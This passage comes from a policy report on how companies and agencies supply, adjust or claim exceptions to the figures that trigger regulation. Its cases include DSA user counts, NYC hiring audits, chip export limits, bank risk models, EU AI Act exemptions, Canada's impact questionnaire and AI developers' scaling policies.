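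A manager often can't tell these tactics from honest work, because good teams also tune carefully and the lower learning rate may be part of a team's normal schedule. If every team follows the same schedule and gets the same tuning budget, nobody can gain by varying them, but a slow starter like B will still lose in the first round. Longer first runs would help B but would not stop a team from reporting its luckiest result. None of these experiments involved teams competing for compute, so they don't show how often teams deliberately tune for early scores.

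### Public computing programmes

Public programmes also have more requests for compute than they can meet, but they usually judge a proposal instead of a partly trained model. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) gives researchers and companies access to a network of supercomputers. In its call for AI projects in science, proposals go through a technical review and a review by experts in the field, who assess them for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for quality of implementation. EuroHPC makes six-month awards in the order in which proposals arrived, so applying early may matter more than getting a slightly better mark.

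Some centres turn such judgements into scores. IT4Innovations, a Czech supercomputing centre, has reviewers give separate marks from 0 to 5 for scientific, computational and institutional readiness, according to its *Evaluation Guidelines for Institutional and Community Access Applications*. The centre aims to use two independent, anonymous reviewers, who must explain every mark in writing. Applicants can't raise these marks by adjusting a learning rate, but a persuasive proposal may help.

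In a 2026 competition for advanced AI, EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winning project up to 2.5 per cent of its network's total computing capacity for a year.

For companies, the application procedure depends on how much compute they request. LUMI, one of the EuroHPC supercomputers, lists a "Fast Lane" that approves projects needing up to 50,000 GPU hours (hours of use of one AI chip) within four working days. Larger projects wait for periodic cut-off dates. Like a regulatory threshold, this limit gives applicants in a hurry a reason to stay below it.

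A technical reviewer can use the formula for training compute given earlier to check a request. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. On chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, this would take about 29,500 GPU hours if the applicant achieves 40 per cent of the peak speed, and 59,000 at 20 per cent. Whether the project qualifies for the Fast Lane could therefore depend on an efficiency figure that the applicant has to estimate before the work begins.

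The National AI Research Resource in the United States and the AI Research Resource in the United Kingdom are comparable programmes. They have their own rules, so the European criteria and limits don't apply to them.

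## What happened where regulated parties supplied their own figures

Companies often supply the figures that determine whether they are regulated, just as applicants for computing time estimate their own efficiency. Online platforms count their own users, and employers in New York City decide for themselves whether a law on hiring software applies to them. The records are longer or clearer in two neighbouring fields, AI chips and bank lending, where outsiders could compare a company's figures with other information.

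### User counts under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, sets stricter rules for services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every six months, each service must publish its average over that period. A platform counts everyone who saw content on it, even if they clicked on nothing and have no account. A search engine counts people who entered a query and saw results. Where possible, companies should leave out bots and count only once anyone who uses both the app and the website.

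Two honest companies could still report different user counts for the same audience. If a service is used on 50 million devices a month, and one in seven belongs to a person already counted on another device, a company that can match devices to people would count about 43 million users, which is below the threshold, while a company that can't would count 50 million.

The retailer Zalando went to court over which users should count. Zalando sells its own goods and also lets other sellers use its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the Act. It had more than 83 million monthly users in the EU, but estimated that only about 31 million of them were platform users, because outside sellers accounted for a little over a third of the value of sales. The European Commission put Zalando in the stricter tier anyway, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in September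 2025. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' products, so the court allowed the Commission to count them all.

The share of sales was a poor substitute for the share of users. Every visitor who sees an outside seller's shoes has used the platform, even if most sales are Zalando's own. But Zalando had stated how it reached its figure, so the dispute is better evidence of a convenient method than of concealment. The ruling removes a possible incentive to keep poor records, since a company that can't tell which users saw outside sellers' products now has to count everyone.

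On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI assistant in the stricter tier. The decision relied on the company's own figure, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Mondaq reports that OpenAI's count covered ChatGPT's search function. The Commission also designated two platforms that day, Reddit with 57.2 million users and the gaming service Roblox with about 46.6 million.

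All three must now assess the risks their services pose to matters such as elections, public security and the well-being of minors. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The companies have four months from notification to comply. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while Mondaq and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) give January 2027.

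OpenAI reported 120.4 million ChatGPT users in October 2025, nearly three times the threshold for designation, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) recounts. The Commission still took ten months to designate ChatGPT because it was unclear whether a service that writes an answer, instead of listing links, is a search engine. Verfassungsblog argued that the Commission should look at what the service does. The Commission eventually took that approach and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had explored ways to designate it three years earlier.

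None of this suggests that OpenAI understated its users, since it published a figure three and a half times the 45 million threshold. Roblox also reported a figure above the threshold, although a count only 3.5 per cent lower would have kept it out of the stricter tier. But a list of designated services wouldn't show undercounting that kept a company below the threshold, because a company that trimmed its count to 44 million wouldn't be on it. A better test would be to collect the published counts of all services and check whether unusually many fall just below 45 million.

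### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates *impact ratios*, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

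The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The law would apply to an employer that gave the tool's score a weight of 34 per cent and an interview and work experience 33 per cent each. If the employer shifted two points from the tool to the interview, the law would no longer apply, although the software would be identical and would probably reject nearly the same people. Nobody outside the company can see the weights.

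*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied how employers used this discretion. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
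|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit, and only 11 had published both documents. Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the rest were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may have decided that its use falls outside the definition, or may have put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Some employers send the notice only to people who apply, and the students did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest should have.

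Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, a real response to the law rather than gaming. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

The published results look good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios (2.3 per cent) below 0.8. (The paper also reports that 96 per cent of audit *reports* had ratios above 0.8, which can't be right for a set of 13 distinct reports.) In a companion study, however, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

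Selective publication could produce this gap even if every audit were accurate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 tools have a poor ratio, and employers publish one in five of the good audits but one in a hundred of the poor ones. The public would see 120 good audits and 4 poor ones, so about 3 per cent of the published audits would be poor, compared with 40 per cent of the tools. This resembles selective submission to a leaderboard, except that each employer hides a bad result instead of choosing its best.

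Employers have a financial reason to withhold unfavourable audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit that uses a published audit as evidence could cost far more. They know of one employer that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York. They say their data are consistent with selective publication but don't prove it. Their sample also leans towards professional jobs, because it came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

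A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

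The 17 potential problems are weak evidence about employers that avoid the law. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit, so all of them had at least acted as if the law applied. The problems concerned such things as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results, and one company could have several. Still, the finding shows that a regulator can miss most of the likely faults even when the documents are public.

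The two studies disagree about whether the department could have looked for hidden cases. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows such investigations but the department rarely opens them. The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department is therefore still unlikely to contact employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't cover them. Both accounts come from firms that advise employers on compliance and may gain from making enforcement sound imminent.

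### Chips designed around an export limit

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The main rule applied to chips that reached both a data transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second and a processing performance of 4,800. Processing performance was calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip needed a licence because it transfers data at 600 gigabytes per second and performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a processing performance of 4,992 (624 × 8).

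Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a transfer rate of 400. It replaced its next-generation chip, the H100, with the H800 in the same way. In October 2023 the department dropped the transfer rate from the rule, so a performance of 4,800 was enough by itself for the rule to apply. It also added lower limits, one starting at 2,400, that depend on a chip's performance per square millimetre. These were meant to stop customers from getting around the rule with many smaller chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368.

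| Chip | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Processing performance | Needed a licence under the 2022 limits | Needed a licence under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | No | No |

The H20 was 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 limit. Its transfer rate, which the rules no longer counted, was back at 900, and its memory was faster than the H100's. That made it good for running trained models, though much weaker for training them. In April 2025 the US government extended the licence requirement to the H20 because of its memory and transfer speeds.

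Nvidia's A800 is an unusually clear example of a chip designed to meet a threshold. The A100 shows what Nvidia sold when no limit applied, and the two chips differ mainly in the specification that the rule limits. Nvidia also explained the A800's purpose, telling Reuters in November 2022 that it met the government's test and that customers couldn't program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia publishes the specifications, and anyone who owns a chip can measure them. AI models rarely have such a counterpart for comparison, so outsiders usually can't tell what a developer would have trained without a compute threshold.

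Nvidia broke no rule, and the A800's slower connection did make it harder to train one model across thousands of chips, which was part of what the government wanted to prevent. But the reduction didn't achieve very much. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower connection. Changing the metric closed that gap within a year, but Nvidia could then see which specifications it could raise again.

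### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banks have to fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses don't fall on depositors or taxpayers. Under older international rules, a bank needed the same proportion of capital for nearly every corporate loan. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A bank benefits when its own estimates are low, because it then needs less capital, which is expensive.

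*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's gradual introduction of the change to study its effects. Supervisors had to approve a bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank estimated risk for all these loans, but its estimates determined the capital requirement for only some of them. The study uses records of corporate loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, held by the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach.

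The main test compares two banks that lent to the same company in the same year. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default, but only one bank's estimate affects its capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that didn't. For a typical company with a reported default probability of 0.38 per cent, correcting for this difference would raise the capital required for an unsecured loan of €100 from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

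This comparison shows that the estimates differ but not which are more accurate, so Behn and colleagues also checked them against defaults. They sorted 237,985 loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported probability of default.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100, using reported figures | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
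|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The underestimate was largest for the loans that looked safest. Underestimating risk also saves a bank the most capital on those loans, because required capital rises steeply at low default probabilities and then flattens out. If the requirement had been calculated from actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 per cent more than they had to hold.

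Germany's recession in 2008 and 2009 probably doesn't fully explain why the banks' models underestimated defaults, although a recession could have that effect even on models built honestly. The models kept underestimating defaults through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

There is an unusual amount of indirect evidence about the banks' intent. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default for the same company in the same year. Banks also charged an average of 8.8 per cent on loans under the new approach and 7.9 per cent on other loans, which suggests they knew the first group was no safer. Supervisors didn't see those rates, and the researchers worked them out from repayment records for a small part of the sample.

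Other results fit less well with simple manipulation. Among banks using models, larger ones understated the risk less than smaller ones. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Most of the understatement came from new loans. Staff may have left unfavourable information out of the model, or there may have been a "winner's curse". If three banks make honest but imprecise estimates for a company, the most optimistic one is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the estimates on its books will be too low on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened too, though they think the interest rates show that banks were aware of the risk. They say their paper isn't about outright fraud.

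*Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares US banks' risk estimates with each other instead of with actual defaults. When several banks share one large loan, each reports its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. The study covers 14,870 such loans and 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, and uses the median estimate for each loan as the benchmark. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The difference between a bank with little capital and one with plenty was as large as one percentage point. Capital requirements are based on the risk-weighted value of loans, and a difference of that size changes this value by 33 per cent for a typical loan.

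The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos looked at how each bank's estimates moved as its own capital changed, so it can't be explained by banks with little capital being permanently less cautious. It was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of banks with little capital were a poorer guide to the interest rates they set, as if the banks had left out information that they used elsewhere. The benchmark is rather weak, because on average only 2.4 of the 15 banks reported on each loan. A bank's own estimate therefore often made up a good part of the median it was compared with.

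Disagreement between banks' risk estimates is by itself weak evidence of gaming. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks gave substantially different estimates for the same loans, but that only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the rest. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) traces part of the disagreement to differences between credit models. The two main studies are persuasive because they found that estimates were lowest where banks gained most from low estimates.

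### Which lessons carry over to AI

The method of the German study would work for some AI figures. A regulator could compare a developer's compute estimate to the European Commission with the figure it gives for the same model where the number has no regulatory effect, such as in a research paper or a cloud contract. It could also check whether developers close to the threshold give lower estimates, as Plosser and Santos did with banks short of capital. But several banks lend to the same company, so their estimates can be compared, whereas usually only the developer knows how much compute went into a model. There are also too few large developers for a weak pattern to stand out.

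Approving a company's method in advance doesn't guarantee accurate figures either. German supervisors examined every model before a bank could use it and required the bank to check it each year, but the underestimates persisted for five years. Behn and colleagues attribute this partly to supervisors looking at one model at a time, when the pattern is clear only across many. They also found a wider gap between capital requirements and losses where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. An AI regulator that lets developers choose their own method of risk assessment should expect a similar problem, though the size of the effect in banking doesn't indicate its size in AI.

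Most importantly, banks' estimates can be checked against actual defaults. A loan either defaults within the year or it doesn't, every bank uses roughly the same definition, and there are enough loans to count. In the safest group of German loans, about 60,000 records, the banks' estimates implied around 36 defaults, but there were more than 300. Most AI risk scores have no comparable outcome. Suppose developers claim that each of 20 models has a 0.06 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, when the true figure is 0.53 per cent, the same error as in that group of loans. The chance of a year with no catastrophe would be 99 per cent at the claimed rate and 90 per cent at the true rate. One year without a catastrophe would therefore give the regulator almost no evidence of which rate was right, and the models would be long out of date before it had enough years of data to judge.

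A few AI figures are closer to the banking case. A hiring tool selects or rejects thousands of people, so an auditor with access to the records can check an employer's impact ratios directly. An auditor could also check user counts against server logs, and training compute against data centre records. The regulator's problem is getting access to these records, and in New York it would first have to find out which employers use the tools.

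## How exceptions to a score arise in law and in company policy

A company that crosses a threshold may be able to accept its figure and ask for different treatment, instead of disputing the figure or lowering it. Some rules let an official decide whether to grant the exception, and others leave the decision to the company or department that wants it.

### Why rules contain exceptions

A rule that is easy to apply will catch some systems it wasn't meant for, such as the speech-transcription model described earlier, which exceeds the compute threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines therefore exempt narrow models above that threshold, and they also cover unusually versatile models below it.

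The developer usually has the test results, the model's design and the plans for its use, while officials have little more than the compute estimate. A rule that lets the developer present this information can correct mistakes that officials would never find. But the developer chooses what to present, and it gains if officials grant the exception.

Exceptions are also easier to make than new rules. The Commission only has to write a reasoned decision to release one model from the stricter tier, but to move the 10^25 threshold it has to adopt a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the EU's member states can block.

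### Arguing a model out of the stricter tier

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the AI Act as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure for systemic-risk models. To obtain an exception, the developer must present its arguments with its two-week notification and show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

The Commission's guidelines make it difficult for a developer to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, because its arguments must "manifestly" call that presumption into question. Officials also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model used 5 × 10^25. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.

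A developer can't avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to its safeguards. If it had trained a powerful model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the Commission would still class it as a systemic-risk model, because the risks remain and the developer must keep assessing them. The refusal training would count only as one of the measures that the stricter tier requires.

Developers gain little by filing weak arguments to delay their duties, because those duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

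An acceptance has no fixed term, but the Commission can reverse it. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its original information turns out to be incomplete or misleading. Many developers will apply before training, when they have only forecasts. If a developer forecasts 60 per cent on a benchmark and the finished model scores 75 per cent, the forecast no longer supports the exception. The developer will normally be the first to know, and must decide whether the difference is substantial enough to report.

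### Designating models below the line

The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to move a model into the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties then begin when the developer learns of the decision. If the developer should have notified the Commission and didn't, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the developer.

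A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

No successful argument or designation seems to have become public so far, and Article 52 wouldn't necessarily reveal a successful argument. It requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, but not a list of the models it has released from the tier. A model could be missing from the published list because its compute was too low, because its developer won an exception or because its developer never notified the Commission. The guidelines don't help outsiders predict whether an argument will succeed either. They give about ten examples of models too narrow to count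 as general-purpose, but no example of an argument that would get a model out of the stricter tier.

### Systems that providers classify themselves

The AI Act has a separate tier for *high-risk* AI systems, which it defines by use instead of compute. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education and border control. Under Article 6(3), though, the provider of a listed system may decide for itself that the system isn't high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

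- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask.

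In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on these limits. According to Mondaq, software that directs a person to relevant data could be doing a preparatory task, but software that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation has a "decisive role" and doesn't qualify. For example, a hiring tool that finds the page of each application listing the candidate's languages might be exempt, but it wouldn't be if it also rated the candidates' suitability. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but judging or predicting something about them is.

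The classification also depends on how the provider describes its product, because the draft guidelines base a system's intended purpose on its instructions, technical documents and advertising. If a provider markets a system for broad use and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. A provider could therefore rule out hiring in the manual without changing the software. Customers might still use it for hiring, but the duties can then pass to them.

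Under Article 6(3), a provider's judgment that its system is not high-risk takes effect without prior approval, whereas a developer that invokes Article 52 keeps its duties until the Commission agrees. National authorities that notice a misclassified system can later reclassify it, and they can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

Providers must register systems for which they claim the exemption in an EU database. Outsiders should therefore be able to count these providers, which they couldn't do with New York employers that decided the hiring law didn't cover them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, kept it but reduced the information that providers must supply, as Mondaq reports, so outsiders may have less to judge each claim by. Nobody can count the providers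 yet, because the regulation also postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027.

### Canada's questionnaire score

Canada's federal government builds an allowance for good safeguards into the score itself. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

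| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

A system's points make up its *raw impact score*, which the tool converts into a percentage of the maximum. A score up to 25 per cent puts the system in Level I (little to no impact), up to 50 in Level II (moderate), up to 75 in Level III (high) and anything above that in Level IV (very high).

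Under these weights, a system with the maximum score for both its impact and the type of decision would have only 60 points, or 35.5 per cent. It would remain in Level II unless it also scored well above zero for its data, design or project risks. Real systems are unlikely to have such an uneven profile, but the example shows how much the level depends on factors other than the harm a decision could do.

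Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask how the department manages the risks. If it gets at least 80 per cent of these points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. A system with a raw score of 56 per cent then has a final score of 0.85 × 56, or 47.6 per cent, and moves from Level III to Level II. (If the rule meant 15 percentage points, the result would be 41 per cent, which is also Level II.)

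The formula applies to every department, so it isn't strictly an exception, but it has much the same effect because two systems with equal raw scores can end up with different duties. The government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a person to make the final decision when a system is in Level III or IV, but allows a Level II system to decide without direct human involvement. Good documentation can therefore allow a system to replace an official rather than advise one.

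The deduction lowers the level only if the raw score is close enough to the line.

| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 29% | II | I |
| 51 to 58% | III | II |
| 76 to 88% | IV | III |

The range widens as scores rise because the deduction is 15 per cent of the score. It covers about half of Level IV, so the deduction has the most influence on the systems with the greatest estimated risk.

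A department also needs at least 62 of the 77 points to get the full 15 per cent deduction, and gets nothing with 61. At a raw score of 56 per cent, that one point can change the level. Departments can choose which points to pursue. Because consultation is worth only 10, a department that consulted nobody could still get 67 points, or 87 per cent, and receive the deduction.

There is a good argument for rewarding safeguards. A system is probably less dangerous if its department has tested the data for bias, records every decision and lets people appeal, and the reward encourages other departments to do the same. The European Commission takes the opposite view under Article 52. The difference is partly practical, since a Canadian department runs its own system and can keep the safeguards in place, while a model developer may have many customers who use the model in ways the developer can't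 control.

### Departments answer for themselves

The department that wants to use a system also fills in the questionnaire. Some questions are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information, but others require judgement. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024) includes the question "Are stakes of the decisions very high?" and a question where departments rate the effect on people's rights from little or none to very high. Many questions about safeguards have two versions, one for existing measures and one for planned measures, so a department can describe its intentions at the design stage. It must complete the assessment again before the system goes into use.

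The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it rewards departments for not knowing. A system that scores 88 points, or 52 per cent, belongs in Level III. If the department is unsure about answers worth four of those points, the system scores 84, just under 50 per cent, and belongs in Level II.

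Departments can also easily find out which answers affect the score. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that the tool updates the score in real time, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites departments to use it as often as they need. This helps an honest team see how a design change would affect its duties, but it would equally help a team that wanted to stay in a lower level find the easiest answer to change. The published results contain only the final answers, so an outsider couldn't tell the two teams apart.

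*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone, and officers still screen the people it approves. For this reason, the immigration department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact." The system received Level II overall. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation, so the assessment includes little about how the sorting affects applicants.

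The researchers compared this rating with discussions among applicants on Reddit. One pregnant woman needed her parents' help before her due date, but they had been refused visas. She feared that another refusal would harm their later chances. Her account is evidence that a visa decision can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the software contributed to the refusal. The department's rating is defensible if it covers only the effect of adding the software, but too low if it covers the decision the software supports. The questionnaire refers to the impacts "that the decision could have", which supports the wider reading.

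### Who checks the Canadian answers

Systems in Levels II to IV must be peer reviewed before they go into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to first check the department's answers against the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. This provides a check on self-assessment. The department must also publish the review or a summary.

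The department chooses the reviewers, however, and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department. Levels II and III require one expert, and Level IV requires two. In the visa case, the reviewer was the National Research Council, another federal body, and Das and colleagues found that it concentrated on the statistical model. The Council praised the department's simple decision tree but suggested trying more complex models. The department declined to adopt them because they would be harder to explain.

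Level I systems need no peer review. In one published case, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list a raw score of 30 points and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low for the deduction. The system was in Level I even without it, with no duty to notify the people affected. Nothing suggests that this score was wrong. But a department with a raw score of 28 per cent could use the deduction to reach Level I, and no outside reviewer would then have to check the answers that qualified it for the deduction.

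*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the central team that maintains the questionnaire offers departments help, which they can decline. The team's director, Benoit Deshaies, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. By August 2024, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Kaye also reports that the team had adjusted the scoring as it added questions, so percentages from different years may not be comparable. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, argues more generally that the value of impact assessments depends on the incentives of the institutions that complete them.

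### Determinations and waivers in the US government

US federal agencies also judge their own systems, but they use categories instead of a score. In memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines an AI use as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. For high-impact uses, agencies must take precautions such as testing before use, assessing the effects and monitoring the system.

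One way an agency can avoid these duties is to determine that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, for instance because staff treat the output as one minor factor among many. New York employers make a similar judgment about their hiring software, and the agency's is just as hard to check from outside.

Alternatively, the agency can accept that the use is high-impact and waive one or more precautions. Its chief AI officer must find in writing that a precaution would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. For example, if an agency uses software to direct ambulances after an earthquake, suspending it for a month of tests could cause more deaths than the tests would prevent, so a waiver would be sensible. The second ground is broader, and an agency is likely to consider most of its operations critical.

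Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them. They also publish annual inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can count the uses that each agency calls high-impact. A drop in that count from one year to the next could mean that the agency retired some systems or that it decided some no longer met the definition, so the count isn't an independent measure of risk. Counts from before 2025 aren't directly comparable, because the previous memorandum used separate categories for effects on rights and on safety.

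### Developers' triggers for full testing

AI developers have written similar rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment of dangerous capabilities when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of further training and other improvements. The 2023 version had set the interval at three months.

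A developer couldn't avoid the compute trigger by taking small steps, because the increase was measured from the last full assessment. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model would need no full assessment on this ground. If the next model had 3.9 times as much again, the total increase would be about 15-fold, well past the trigger. But Anthropic made the estimate itself, and no standard method exists for converting a better training method into an equivalent amount of compute. If a company used twice the training compute and estimated the gain from better methods at 1.9-fold when it was 2.1-fold, it would put the total increase at 3.8-fold instead of 4.2-fold, below the trigger instead of above it.

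### Clauses that depend on competitors

The 2024 policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that its model would add little to the risk in that case. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. OpenAI promises that before relaxing a requirement it will confirm that the risks have changed, announce the change publicly, and check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

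The companies' reasoning is strongest when a single harmful model is enough to cause the damage. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by blocking them, and it loses customers who had no bad intentions. The reasoning is weaker when risk grows with the number of such models. A second unprotected model may be cheaper, better known or available in more countries, and it gives attackers an alternative if the first company fixes its model.

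These clauses can also reinforce each other. If company A relaxes its safeguards because B's are weak, C can cite both to justify relaxing its own. Each company may be right that its own step adds little risk, but together the steps remove protections that all of them would have preferred to keep. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because OpenAI's standard still falls whenever a competitor's does. OpenAI also has to judge a rival's safeguards from the outside, and it has a commercial reason to think badly of them.

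Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This exception is broader than the one in the 2024 policy, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a competitor was creating a serious risk. Under the new policy, a competitor only has to be close behind for Anthropic not to pause. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little for safety if less careful companies carry on. But competitors will usually be close behind when the pressure to take risks is greatest, so the promise to pause will probably not apply when it is most needed.

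### How the exceptions compare

| Exception | Who decides | Main evidence | Effect on duties | How long it lasts | What the public can see |
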